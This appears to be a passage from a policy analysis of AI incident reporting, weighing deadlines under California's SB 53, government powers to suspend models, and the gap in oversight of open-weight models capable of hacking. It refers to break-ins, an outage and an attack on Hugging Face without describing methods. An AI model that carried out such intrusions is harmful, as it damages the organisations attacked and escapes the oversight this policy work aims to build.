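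These lead times make the designs look somewhat better than they are. Only the February forecast would clearly have come before the first harm if we count from Anthropic's own break-ins in April. Screening would still have been valuable, because it would have turned the first incident into a warning about the next ones.

The incident deadlines matter more than they appear to in the table. A report filed within 72 hours of the 4 July outage could have reached officials before the attack on Hugging Face ended, and perhaps before it began. Under California's 15-day deadline, the report would have been due on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly. Both dates assume that companies would have to report problems that stayed inside their own networks, a broader requirement than the one in OpenAI's proposed amendment.

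Officials would then have needed the power to intervene, since OpenAI kept training the models after the outage. The Frontier Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let the government suspend the development or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". An internal outage might not have met that standard.

### The blind spot for open-weight models

Most of these designs require a company to observe its models, which no developer can do when people run open-weight models on their own computers. SB 53 also requires incident reports only for frontier models, which Wiley defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and merely encourages them for other models. The rules on internal use apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

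California's legislature wrote in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or those behind the frontier, may come to pose a significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The White House planned in August to extend its review to open-weight models once they reach the frontier. That would be too late for many hazards, because a model can be dangerous while still several months behind the frontier.

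Tests of closed models offer a partial substitute. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra in early September. If open-weight models still trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, equally skilled open-weight models will be free to download between about January and April 2027. The AI Security Institute could publish such an estimate with every new result and revise it as the gap changes. Defenders would then know roughly how long they have to prepare. A late estimate would do more damage than usual because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.
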